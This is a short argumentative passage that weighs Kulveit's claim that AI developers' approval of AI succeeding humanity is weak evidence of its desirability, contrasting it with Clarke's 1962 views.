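If Kulveit is right that AI developers would tend to welcome succession whether or not it was good, the fact that many of them welcome it is very weak evidence that it would be good. His explanation fits Clarke less well, because Clarke wasn't building AI in 1962 and had no need to excuse himself for it.
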